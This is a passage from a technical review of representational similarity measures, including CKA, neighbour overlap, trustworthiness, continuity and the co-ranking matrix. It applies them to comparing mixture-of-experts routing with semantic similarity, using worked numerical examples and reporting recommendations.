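With 10,000 texts and k = 10, a trustworthiness of 0.9 means that a text's 10 nearest neighbours by routing rank, on average, almost 1,000 places outside its 10 nearest neighbours by meaning. Few readers would guess this from the score, particularly because unrelated representations score about 0.5 rather than 0.

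### Continuity and the direction of the question

Continuity is the same calculation with the two spaces exchanged. It starts from the missed neighbours, which belong to A(i) but not to B(i), and takes their ranks in the routing matrix. If r′(i, j) is the rank of j by routing distance from i, then

continuity = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (r′(i, j) − k)

where the sum covers all the missed neighbours. The derivation of the denominator is the same as before.

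Venna and Kaski compare trustworthiness and continuity to precision and recall in a search engine. Precision is the share of results that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the results. Trustworthiness is a version of precision that weights each false neighbour by its distance in meaning, and continuity is a version of recall that weights each missed neighbour by its distance in routing. Without these weights, the two scores would be equal. The meaning and routing lists each have k members, so there are as many false neighbours as missed ones, and precision and recall both equal the overlap between the lists. The scores differ only because the false neighbours' distances in meaning can differ from the missed neighbours' distances in routing.

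Flattening a globe shows how this happens. If you squash it, opposite sides of the world land on top of each other. This creates many false neighbours, which lowers trustworthiness, but continuity stays high because places that were close together stay close. If you instead cut the globe open and spread it flat, nearly all the places that look close on the map are close in reality, but the cut separates some places that belong together, which lowers continuity. *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity* (Venna and Kaski, 2005) introduces a mapping method with a parameter that controls the balance between these two behaviours. Shifting it towards preserving the original neighbourhoods tended to lower trustworthiness and raise continuity, up to a point.

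A method's scores for trustworthiness and for preserving the original neighbourhoods can differ widely. In the tests with yeast and mouse genes, hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar items, had the most trustworthy neighbourhoods of fewer than ten genes, but it was by far the worst at preserving the original neighbourhoods.

A router can make both kinds of mistake. If it sends organic chemistry and baking to the same experts, it creates false neighbours. If it divides bread recipes between two groups of experts that do much the same job, it separates true neighbours. Kaski and colleagues considered trustworthiness more important for maps because people notice what is close together and draw conclusions from it. That reason doesn't apply to routing, because nobody is reading a map. Trustworthiness tests whether inputs that share a route have similar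 meanings, while continuity tests whether inputs with similar meanings share a route. Most discussions of semantic routing start from the claim that similar inputs share a route, and a paper that makes this claim but reports only trustworthiness has tested its converse.

It is also easy to mix up trustworthiness and continuity. The trustworthiness of routing with meaning as the reference is, by definition, the continuity of meaning with routing as the reference. If a researcher passes the two matrices to a program in the wrong order, the program will return a plausible value for the other measure.

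### Three correct scores for six sentences

For the baking and cycling sentences at k = 1, linear CKA is 0.93, trustworthiness is 0.75 and neighbour overlap is 0. The last two can be calculated from a short table.

| Sentence | Nearest in meaning | Nearest in routing | Rank of the routing neighbour in meaning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | 2 | 1 |
| b | a | c | 2 | 1 |
| c | b | a | 2 | 1 |
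| d | e | f | 2 | 1 |
| e | d | f | 2 | 1 |
| f | e | d | 2 | 1 |

The second and third columns differ in every row, so the overlap is 0. But each false neighbour ranks second instead of first, so the total penalty is only 6. The worst case for n = 6 and k = 1 is 6 · 1 · (12 − 3 − 1)/2 = 24, so trustworthiness is 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. With the *EpiVECS* denominator of 30, it would be 0.80. Continuity is also 0.75, because each missed neighbour ranks second in routing.

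The scores differ because they measure different things. CKA is high because routing preserves the broad division between topics. The overlap is 0 because routing never places the right sentence nearest. Trustworthiness falls between them because routing always places the second-closest sentence nearest, which gives a penalty of 1 out of a maximum of 4. This score of 0.75 depends heavily on the small number of sentences. If routing made the same mistake with 1,000 sentences, overlap would still be 0 but trustworthiness would be 0.999.

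The altered versions of the routing weights from the discussion of CKA show more of the differences:

| Routing | Linear CKA | Label consistency | Neighbour overlap | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as given | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Order within topics corrected | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order within topics reversed | 0.89 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All of the weight on the top expert | 0.94 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
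| Weights of c and d exchanged | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Correcting the order within topics raises CKA by only 0.05 but raises the overlap from 0 to 1. Reversing the order gives a lower CKA than the scrambled weights do, although all the neighbour scores except label consistency are higher. Most sentences keep the same nearest neighbour when their order is reversed, but the relation between topics changes. Sentence c is the baking sentence closest in meaning to cycling, yet after the reversal it has the lowest weight on the cycling expert. CKA takes this change into account, but the nearest-neighbour lists don't.

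In the row for the top expert, all the baking sentences have identical routes, so they tie as each other's nearest neighbours. Kaski and colleagues average over all possible orders of tied sentences, treating each order as equally likely, and the table does this for the overlap as well. Each sentence then has an even chance of getting the right neighbour. So a router that doesn't distinguish between sentences within a topic scores higher than the one in the example on CKA and on every neighbour score except label consistency, where both get 1.

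Exchanging the weights of c and d makes routing place a cycling sentence among the baking ones. The overlap stays at 0, so it doesn't reflect this change, but trustworthiness drops from 0.75 to 0.38. This is also the only row where trustworthiness and continuity differ, and sentence e shows why they can. Its nearest neighbour in routing is f, which is one place out in meaning. Its nearest neighbour in meaning is d, which is now fourth in routing, three places out. Sentence e therefore lowers continuity more than trustworthiness, but across all six sentences trustworthiness falls further.

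Venna and Kaski's comparison of mapping methods contains a similar disagreement on a larger scale. They arranged 1,000 points in six clusters, placed symmetrically in three dimensions, and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance. By the variance formula for CKA, any PCA projection from three dimensions to two has a linear CKA of at least √(2/3), about 0.82, with the original data. But this projection was less trustworthy than an average random projection because it placed two of the clusters on top of each other.

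### Order without distance

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap, trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of the distances from each input. *From Plato to Aristotle*, a 2026 paper by Shi, Han and colleagues, shows how this affects neighbour overlap and CKA when all the distances in one representation are stretched or compressed by a strictly increasing function, so that larger distances stay larger. Every input keeps the same neighbours, so the overlap doesn't change. CKA generally does change, and it can come close to zero if the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs.

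In an extreme version of the example, the layer has six experts and each of the six sentences has one expert almost to itself. All the sentences are then nearly the same distance apart in routing, but tiny differences in the remaining logits keep the distances in the same order as in meaning. Overlap, trustworthiness and continuity are therefore all exactly 1, while linear CKA is about 1/√5, or 0.45. With a thousand sentences along a line and as many experts, CKA would be about 0.03. Such a low value would suggest that the routing has lost almost all the semantic structure, even though it preserves the order of the distances.

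Shi and colleagues also separate the effect of a stretch from the effect of noise. If the distances in one representation are a stretched version of those in the other plus independent random errors, then for large samples

CKA ≈ CKA(stretch alone) / √(1 + σ²/s²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and s measures the overall spread of the stretched distances. Errors a fifth as large as the spread would lower CKA by only about 2%. They could do far more damage to neighbourhoods. The overlap falls whenever an error carries an input across the boundary between the k-th neighbour and the next one, and in data of moderate dimension the eleventh neighbour is typically just a few per cent further away than the tenth, in squared distance. CKA is therefore sensitive to a systematic stretch and tolerant of small errors, while neighbour overlap is the other way round.

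Shi and colleagues prove that this kind of stretch can arise between two learners even if both learn the same relations between inputs. Their learners are idealised, and each trains on pairs of related inputs with a different version of contrastive training, which pulls related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart. As the training data grow, the two come to agree completely on which distances are larger, but one compresses long distances much more than the other, so CKA between them tends to a value below 1. A router and a sentence encoder differ in many more ways than these two learners, so there is little reason to expect them to compress distances in the same way. A low CKA together with a high neighbour overlap may reflect only this difference in compression.

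CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways. It includes distant pairs, which makes it more global, and it uses the sizes of similarities instead of their order. Researchers can change either property separately. CKNNA and CKA with a narrow RBF kernel concentrate on close pairs but still use sizes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses a score that is meant to be global but does not use sizes. The score is based on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The method builds one for each representation and counts the links that two trees share. This score mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1, because every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared ones on the pairs of vision and language models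 that Shi and colleagues studied.

Neighbour scores can also miss changes in how whole clusters are arranged. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sentences about baking, soup and cycling, in three tight clusters at 0, 10 and 20 on the semantic line. A router keeps each cluster intact but swaps the positions of soup and cycling, so baking is closer to cycling than to soup. If k is smaller than the number of other sentences in a cluster, every sentence keeps the same neighbours. Overlap, trustworthiness and continuity all remain 1, whereas linear CKA falls to about 0.25.

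## How should routing be turned into vectors and normalised?

Researchers choose which router outputs go into each row of the routing matrix and how to rescale them. These choices can change the scores even though the router stays the same. In the baking and cycling example, recording each sentence's top expert instead of its routing weights raised neighbour overlap from 0 to 0.50.

### The candidate vectors

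Consider again the token with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, in a layer with four experts and m = 2. It has at least four possible routing vectors:

| Vector | Values for this token | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Router logits | (2, 1, 0, −1) | Any bias that affects which experts run |
| Full softmax weights | (0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03) | The same bias, and the overall level of the logits |
| Weights of the selected experts, rescaled | (0.73, 0.27, 0, 0) | How close the other experts came to selection |
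| Binary selection | (1, 1, 0, 0) | How the layer divides the weight between the selected experts |

Logits and full weights describe how the router scores every expert, including those that don't run. The other two vectors describe what the layer does with the token. The difference matters most when experts near the selection cutoff have almost equal logits. Suppose two tokens have logits (2, 1.01, 1, −1) and (2, 1, 1.01, −1). Their logits are 0.014 apart and their full softmax weights only 0.003 apart. But under top-2 routing, the second expert runs for one token and the third expert for the other, so their rescaled weights are 0.38 apart. Full weights are better for studying what the router distinguishes, and selected weights for studying whether similar inputs get the same computation.

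With a load-balancing bias like Kimi K3's, ranking the router logits doesn't show which experts were selected. Researchers have to record the selected experts while the model runs, or save the bias along with the logits.

*Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* used different vectors for its CKA scores and its lists of neighbouring words. It calculated CKA from the rescaled weights of selected experts, but built the word lists from complete weights, averaged over every occurrence of a word.

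For whole texts, a common choice is to count how often each expert runs. A text of T tokens fills T · m expert slots, and an expert's usage frequency is its share of them. Frequencies lose the order of the tokens, the routing weights, and which experts ran together. If one token uses experts 1 and 2 and the next uses 3 and 4, the frequencies are the same as if the first had used 1 and 3 and the second 2 and 4.

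*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares routing for Hebrew and English and records two other quantities for each expert: its average softmax weight and its activation rate (the share of tokens that use it). An expert that often narrowly misses selection has a high average weight and a low activation rate. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses average weights because counts gave sharper distributions with more variance, which were harder to average.

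An expert's activation rate is its usage frequency multiplied by m, the number of experts active per token. This constant factor doesn't change CKA or neighbour lists, but the two quantities are easy to confuse. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) normalises the counts in each layer to sum to one, which gives usage frequencies, but then gives the activation rate m/E as the value expected from uniform routing over E experts. The expected usage frequency is 1/E, which for 64 experts with 8 active is 0.016 instead of 0.125.

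Researchers can also join the vectors from all layers end to end. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, join full softmax weights, while Avinash joins usage frequencies. Both studied versions of OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, so both vectors have 1,024 numbers. The two vectors still aren't equivalent, because Li and Zhou's describes only the last token of a text.

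The Gram matrix of a joined vector is the sum of the layers' Gram matrices, so a few layers with high variance can determine its CKA. This is a realistic risk because *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* found that routing weights become more concentrated on a few experts in later layers. Avinash avoids the problem by calculating cosine similarity separately for each layer and averaging the results. For CKA, the simplest equivalent is to report one score per layer.

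### Different logits, same routing

Two tokens with logits (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) both get softmax weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies every exponential by e³, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The ranking also stays the same, so the layer routes both tokens identically. Yet their logit vectors are √27, or about 5.2, apart, so a neighbour search on the logits would count them as very different.

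Subtracting each token's average logit from all its logits fixes this, turning both vectors into (1, 0, −1). This centring across experts is separate from the centring inside CKA, which subtracts each expert's average over all inputs and leaves the shift between two tokens in place.

Shifts of this kind can dominate CKA. Suppose a layer has E experts and its logits, once centred across experts, vary equally in every direction. Suppose each token also has an unrelated shift that varies as much as a typical centred logit. Because the shift moves all E logits together, it forms one component with about E times the variance of any other. The variance formula for CKA then gives a score of about 1/√E between the raw and centred logits. With 64 experts, the score is about 0.125, even though both sets of logits produce the same routing.

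Load-balancing losses give a theoretical reason to expect such shifts. Many developers train routers with these losses, which penalise uneven use of experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show in a simplified model that the penalty pushes the router towards adding the same amount to every expert's logit for the part that all hidden states share. If tokens contain different amounts of that shared part, their logits are shifted by different amounts, which does not affect routing.

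Centring logits across experts is wrong for routers that use a sigmoid, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the weights. With two active experts, adding 3 to each of the logits (2, 1, 0) changes the rescaled sigmoid weights from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.503 and 0.497.

### Ties between selections

Binary vectors have a different problem: they may take too few distinct values. With 8 experts and 2 active, only 28 selections are possible, so among 1,000 tokens, at least 36 must share the same one. Each of those 36 has at least 35 others at distance zero, so the choice of its ten nearest neighbours is arbitrary.

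With 64 experts and 8 active, there are about 4.4 billion possible selections, so exact duplicates would be rare if the router used them evenly. Real routers favour some combinations, which produces more duplicates. Even without duplicates, many distances are tied, because two tokens can share only 0 to 8 experts and so there are only nine possible distances. If selections were random, a token in a sample of 1,000 would share four or more experts with about 6 others and exactly three with about 48. Its ten nearest neighbours would then be those 6 plus an arbitrary 4 of the 48.

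Programs often break ties by row number. When both matrices contain many ties, as when a study compares two routers or uses topic labels as the reference, this can make neighbour lists agree only because the rows are in the same order. In the extreme case, two routers that each send every token to one fixed set of experts would have a neighbour overlap of 1, because the program would list the same first k rows for both. Averaging over all orders of the tied tokens, as Kaski and colleagues do, avoids this. Using weights instead of selections also avoids it, if weights suit the research question.

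### Centring, scaling and the choice of distance

Neighbour scores require a distance measure, usually Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. If the rows have unit length, both give the same neighbours, because squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2 · cosine similarity. Otherwise the neighbours can differ. Cosine similarity also depends on whether the data were first centred over inputs.

Suppose a layer's average weights are (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), and compare token a, with weights (0.62, 0.24, 0.14), to two others:

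| Token | Weights | Cosine with a, before centring | Cosine with a, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0.70, 0.30, 0.00) | 0.978 | 0.98 |
| c | (0.60, 0.18, 0.22) | 0.989 | −0.94 |

Before centring, c is a's nearer neighbour, mostly because all three tokens rely on the first expert. Centring makes b nearer because a and b depart from the average in almost the same direction. Centred vectors better capture what distinguishes the tokens, but they are unreliable for tokens close to the average, because a tiny change in weights can flip their direction. Gröger and colleagues centre over inputs by default for every score, including neighbour overlap, so a study that uses cosine similarity without centring isn't directly comparable with theirs.

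Scaling rows to unit length removes information about how strongly the router favoured some experts over others. The centred logits (1, 0, −1) and (4, 0, −4) become identical, although the top expert's softmax weight is 0.67 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026), in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, scale every row this way before calculating linear CKA. This is legitimate, but it produces a different score from the one Kornblith and colleagues defined.

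| Operation on the routing matrix | Linear CKA | Euclidean neighbours | Cosine neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre over inputs | Same | Same | Can change |
| Add a fixed bias to each expert's column | Same | Same | Can change |
| Multiply everything by one positive constant | Same | Same | Same |
| Renumber the experts | Same | Same | Same |
| Centre logits across experts | Can change | Can change | Can change |
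| Scale each row to unit length | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Give every expert's column equal variance | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Apply the softmax or drop unselected experts | Can change | Can change | Can change |

*Geometric Stability* (2026) tested several of these operations after removing the 30 largest components from a representation. It compared the result with the original using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples and can be negative. CKA was −0.076 with or without centring, −0.083 with both centring and unit-length rows, and −0.054 after whitening, which equalises the variance in all directions. Centring alone raised a stability score based on cosine distance from 0.28 to 0.42.

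Routing weights that sum to one are also probabilities, and Euclidean distance treats a change from 0.01 to 0.07 like a change from 0.54 to 0.60. The usual alternative is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two weight vectors p and q with midpoint r = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_e · log(p_e / r_e) + ½ Σ q_e · log(q_e / r_e)

where both sums run over the experts. Take the weights (0.60, 0.39, 0.01). By Euclidean distance, (0.60, 0.33, 0.07) is closer to them than (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) is, at 0.085 against 0.141. By the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with natural logarithms, the order reverses, at 0.118 against 0.072, because a rarely used expert has become seven times more important.

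*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports the square root of the divergence because, unlike the divergence, it is a true distance. Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the values, so the neighbour lists are the same either way.

Comparing divergences across layers requires another adjustment, because later layers concentrate their weights more. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* and *RA-MoE* (2026) both normalise by entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. *RA-MoE* divides the divergence by the gap between the largest possible entropy, log E, and the average entropy of the two vectors. This gap differs from pair to pair, so the adjustment can change which inputs are nearest neighbours within a layer, and studies that use it should report it.

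### From tokens to texts

Routers work on tokens, whereas sentence embeddings describe whole texts. To compare the two, researchers have to pool the routing of a text's tokens into one vector, usually by averaging over all tokens or keeping only the last token's routing.

Li and Zhou compared two options in DeepSeekMoE-16B, using the last token's routing weights and averaging the weights over all tokens. They tested both on five collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score was the rank correlation between these ratings and the similarity of the routing weights, multiplied by 100. The last token scored 61.18 on average, compared with 46.03 for the average over all tokens. Both figures come from a prompt that asks the model to express the sentence's meaning in one word, which makes the model summarise the sentence at the last token. Without the prompt, the last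 token scored only about 41 on average. Using the last token may therefore be a poor choice for ordinary text, and a study that adds such a prompt partly measures the prompt's effect.

Averaging over tokens makes the result depend on the length of the text. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared vector μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Averaging preserves μ but cancels much of the noise, so longer texts end up closer to μ. For texts of a and b tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

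1 / (√(1 + ρ/a) · √(1 + ρ/b)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

With the simulation's values (d = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10), this gives 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens and 0.71 for two of 100, even though the vectors have no content. In four code models, the ratio of lengths alone explained 52–75% of the variation in how much closer solutions in other programming languages were to Python than to each other. These experiments used hidden states, but average routing weights should show the same effect because they combine a shared pattern of expert use with variation between tokens.

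Mitra and Kumar recommend linear CKA instead, and they apply it to individual tokens matched between two texts. (They also wrongly describe CKA as invariant to all invertible linear transformations.) Text length can still distort CKA on pooled vectors, because short texts retain more noise, so they lie further from the average and count for more. Neighbour lists are biased towards long texts, which lie near the centre and so tend to be close to everything. If the sentence encoder also averages over tokens, length can affect both matrices in the same way and raise the score. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens removes most of this problem.

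### Extreme first tokens

In most language models, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so if every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's hidden state is always identical. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that even without a marker, the first token's hidden state becomes very large from a certain layer onwards and points in almost the same direction for every input.

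A single extreme token can distort an average over tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs, until he left out the first position. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), one token, if extreme enough, makes a single direction dominate the matrix of a text's hidden states.

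Normalisation before the router scales down tokens with extreme values, which limits how much they distort the logits, but it doesn't make the first token informative. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tokens with extreme values consistently and strongly activate the same few experts. The first token also still appears as an outlier when Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compare hidden-state distances with logit distances in five models. If the first token has a fixed route, it contributes 1/T of the usage frequencies in a text of T tokens, or 10% for 10 tokens and 1% for 100, so this is another way that text length affects the score. Researchers should leave the first token out, or at least show that doing so doesn't matter.

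Dropping the first token isn't always enough. Cárdenas Piepereit excluded it when comparing the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for untrained copies with random weights, yet neighbour overlap was higher after training, at 0.18–0.30 against 0.05–0.06. He attributes the lower CKA after training to a few coordinates with very large values. This is plausible but untested, and the comparison used only 24 pairs of words or concepts.

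### What a study has to report

To reproduce a CKA result, readers need to know which version of CKA was used. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the code behind five papers and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in it. The versions differed in the kernel, in how they estimated HSIC and in whether they converted the result, for example into an angle. These versions gave widely different scores on the same two datasets.

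For routing, a reader who wants to repeat the calculation needs to know:

- the exact model, the layers, and whether the study scored the layers separately or joined them
- the form of the routing vector, including any selection bias and any rescaling of the selected weights
- the prompt, the lengths of the texts, which tokens the study left out and how it pooled the rest
- every centring and scaling step for both matrices, in order, since centring before unit-length scaling gives a different result from centring after it
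- the version of CKA, the distance behind each neighbour list and the treatment of ties

Publishing the logits for every token, along with any selection bias, would let other researchers calculate the weights, selections and frequencies themselves.

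## How much does the result depend on neighbourhood size?

For the baking and cycling sentences, going from k = 1 to k = 2 raises neighbour overlap from 0 to 1 and trustworthiness from 0.75 to 1, although the routing is the same. Each sentence has two others on its topic, so at k = 2 both of its neighbour lists contain exactly those two. The scores at k = 2 therefore depend only on whether routing keeps the topics apart, not on how it orders sentences within a topic.

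| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1 |

At k = 3 and k = 4, the lists have to include sentences on the other topic, and the routing-based lists include some wrong ones. At k = 5, every list contains all the other sentences, so the overlap is always 1, even for random routing.

### What small and large neighbourhoods measure

At small k, tiny differences in distance decide which inputs count as neighbours. This gets worse in high dimensions, where distances become nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with random points in 300 dimensions. Most distances were around 25 and none was below 20, so a little noise is likely to change which point is nearest.

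Duplicates can also fill small neighbourhoods. Two copies of the same text have identical routing and identical embeddings, so each is the other's nearest neighbour in both matrices, whatever the router does. *Back into Plato's Cave* removed duplicates before comparing images with their captions, since one caption, "coat of arms", appeared 2,716 times. Even so, most of the image-caption matches that remained at k = 1 in the largest collections were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

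When the inputs are single tokens, common words cause a similar problem. Suppose a sample of 50,000 tokens contains "the" 3,000 times, and both matrices place these occurrences together. If the router's output depends on the word but not its context, the ten nearest neighbours of each occurrence would be random other occurrences. For these tokens, the overlap at k = 10 would be about 0.003, but trustworthiness would be 0.97, which would make the router look as if it preserves meaning very well.

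At large k, the scores mostly measure whether inputs share a topic or domain. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), another study of routing whole queries, examined the 100 training examples nearest to each query in an encoder's embeddings. On two collections, 95.5% and 97.3% of these neighbours came from the same family of benchmarks as the query. A router that distinguished little more than benchmark families could therefore reach similar label consistency.

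We can calculate how much overlap topics alone produce. Suppose each topic has t inputs, the semantic reference keeps topics together, and the router recognises the topic but arranges the inputs within it at random. As long as k is at most t − 1, both lists draw their k members from the same t − 1 inputs, so the expected overlap is

k / (t − 1)

If two models' neighbour lists agree only on topic, their expected overlap is k divided by the number of other items in the topic. This grows steadily with k and reaches 1 when the neighbourhood covers the whole topic. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports overlaps of 0.48–0.68 between pairs of vision models at k = 10, with one image per class. With twenty images per class, the range rose to 0.73–0.82, because the neighbour lists filled up with images of the same class. Agreement on class alone would have given an overlap of 10/19, or 0.53.

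### Ten neighbours out of how many?

A value of k means little without n, because ten neighbours are 5% of 200 inputs but only 0.05% of 20,000. The table shows the results for the router that recognises only topics, as a dataset with 20 equal topics grows.

| Inputs | Inputs per topic | Overlap at k = 10 | Trustworthiness at k = 10 | Overlap at k = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
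| 2,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The router encodes the same information in every row, yet its overlap at k = 10 falls from 0.90 to 0.01. Trustworthiness hardly changes, because a wrong neighbour on the right topic is never very far down the semantic ranking. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) notes more generally that, at a fixed k, neighbourhood scores fall as the pool grows, even if the relation between two models stays the same.

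*Back into Plato's Cave* found this pattern in real data. At k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. When k was set to n/100, the overlap stayed roughly constant.

But a larger pool doesn't always lower the score this much. When the same team compared two language models from one family, overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the pool grew to a million. Those two models agree on fine distinctions as well as broad ones, so they still pick the same neighbours when closer candidates become available. A steep fall in overlap therefore suggests that two representations agree only on broad groups. Comparing overlap at k = 10 between studies is informative only if their datasets are similar in size and composition.

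### The co-ranking matrix

The co-ranking matrix contains everything needed to calculate overlap, trustworthiness and continuity at every k. Lee and Verleysen introduced it to evaluate maps of complicated data. The entry in row r and column c counts the pairs in which one input is the r-th nearest to the other in meaning and the c-th nearest in routing. For the six sentences it is:

| | 1st in routing | 2nd in routing | 3rd in routing | 4th in routing | 5th in routing |
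|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st in meaning | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd in meaning | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd in meaning | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4th in meaning | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5th in meaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Perfect routing would put every count on the diagonal. The overlap at k is the sum of the counts in the first k rows and first k columns, divided by nk. At k = 3, for example, the sum is 15, so the overlap is 15/18, or 0.83. The false neighbours are below this block, in rows beyond k, and trustworthiness penalises each one by its row number minus k. The missed neighbours are to the right of the block, and continuity penalises each one by its column number minus k.

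Plotting the overlap for every k gives a quality curve. The raw curve always ends at 1, so researchers usually subtract the overlap expected by chance, k/(n − 1). For the six sentences, the difference is largest at k = 2, the number of other sentences that share each sentence's topic. Lee and Verleysen average the uncorrected overlap up to this peak to measure local quality, and from the peak onwards to measure global quality. Here, local quality is 0.50 and global quality is 0.93.

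Another option is to reduce the curve to one number. *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE* (2020), a paper on drawing maps of data, rescales the overlap at each k so that chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1, then averages the results with weight 1/k. This favours small neighbourhoods without a hard cut-off. *GroupEnc* (2023) uses a logarithmic scale for k to measure local structure and a linear scale to measure global structure. For the six sentences, the average weighted by 1/k is 0.26 and the plain average is 0.43. Averaging replaces the choice of k with a choice of weights, which also needs to be justified.

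Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues (2011), in *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?*, object that in neighbour overlap, k determines both which inputs count as neighbours and which rank changes count as errors. At k = 10, a neighbour that drops from 10th place to 11th counts as an error, but one that drops from 1st to 10th does not. They illustrate the problem with a row of 20 equally spaced points in which adjacent points swap places. No rank changes by more than 4, yet the overlap at k = 5 is below 1.

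They propose two parameters instead. The first, κ_s, sets the size of the neighbourhood, and a pair counts if either of its ranks is at most κ_s. The second, κ_t, is the largest acceptable difference between the two ranks. Their formula divides the number of acceptable pairs by n · κ_s, so the score can exceed 1. For the six sentences with both parameters at 1, the score is 2. Dividing by the number of pairs that count avoids this.

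With that correction and a tolerance of one rank, the six sentences score 1 at every neighbourhood size, because every count in the matrix is on or next to the diagonal. That tolerance seems far too large when there are only five ranks. But among 20,000 sentences, a tolerance of a few ranks would ignore little more than noise, so the proposal makes more sense for datasets of realistic size.

### Hubs

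High-dimensional data often contains hubs, which are inputs that appear on very many neighbour lists. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) explains that central points tend to be close to many others at once. A hub can be on hundreds of lists but has only k places on its own, so many of its neighbour relations are one-sided.

The usual measure is an input's k-occurrence, the number of nearest-neighbour lists it appears on. The average is always k, because each of the n inputs has a list of k neighbours, but the spread can be large. *GICDM* (2026) measured k-occurrence in several sets of image embeddings. Even in the least affected set, the most frequent 1% of images appeared on more than four times as many lists as the average image at k = 5, while 10% of images appeared on none.

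Hubs can raise or lower the overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 texts, k is 10, and the same ten texts are on half of all the lists in both matrices, perhaps because they are unusually long. Even if the lists are otherwise unrelated, two lists for the same text will share about 2.5 hubs, so the overlap is about 0.25 instead of 0.01. In general, when the two matrices have the same k-occurrences but unrelated lists, the overlap is approximately

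(k/n) · (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the k-occurrences divided by their mean. Subtracting k/(n − 1) does not remove this effect. The matrices do share something here, namely which texts are central, but that is not evidence that texts with similar meanings have similar routes.

If only the routing matrix has these hubs, they lower the overlap instead. They take up half the places on the routing lists, and few of those places can be correct, because each hub is on only about ten semantic lists. The overlap therefore can't exceed about 0.51, however well the router handles the other texts.

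Scaling vectors to unit length can reduce hubness, where some points appear on far more neighbour lists than others. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) calculated the share of places on neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for every point to appear equally often. In the most affected case for normally distributed random data at k = 10, scaling reduced this share from 0.61 to 0.12. Routing vectors may behave differently from simulated data. Researchers can check their own data by calculating the k-occurrences in both matrices, which takes almost no extra work once the neighbour lists exist.

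### Which k do researchers use?

Most of the recent studies that use neighbour overlap report it for only one small k. Yashwante and Yu (2026), in *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, trained small networks to bring together the representations of a series of numbers, a plot of it and a written description. They used k = 5 on at most 2,000 examples because they wanted a local measure and thought a larger k would make it global. Overlap was low, at 0.08–0.13 in one set of models, while measures of global similarity were high. They conclude that strong global similarity does not guarantee agreement on neighbours, which is reasonable, but one value of k can't show how large a neighbourhood has to be before the representations agree.

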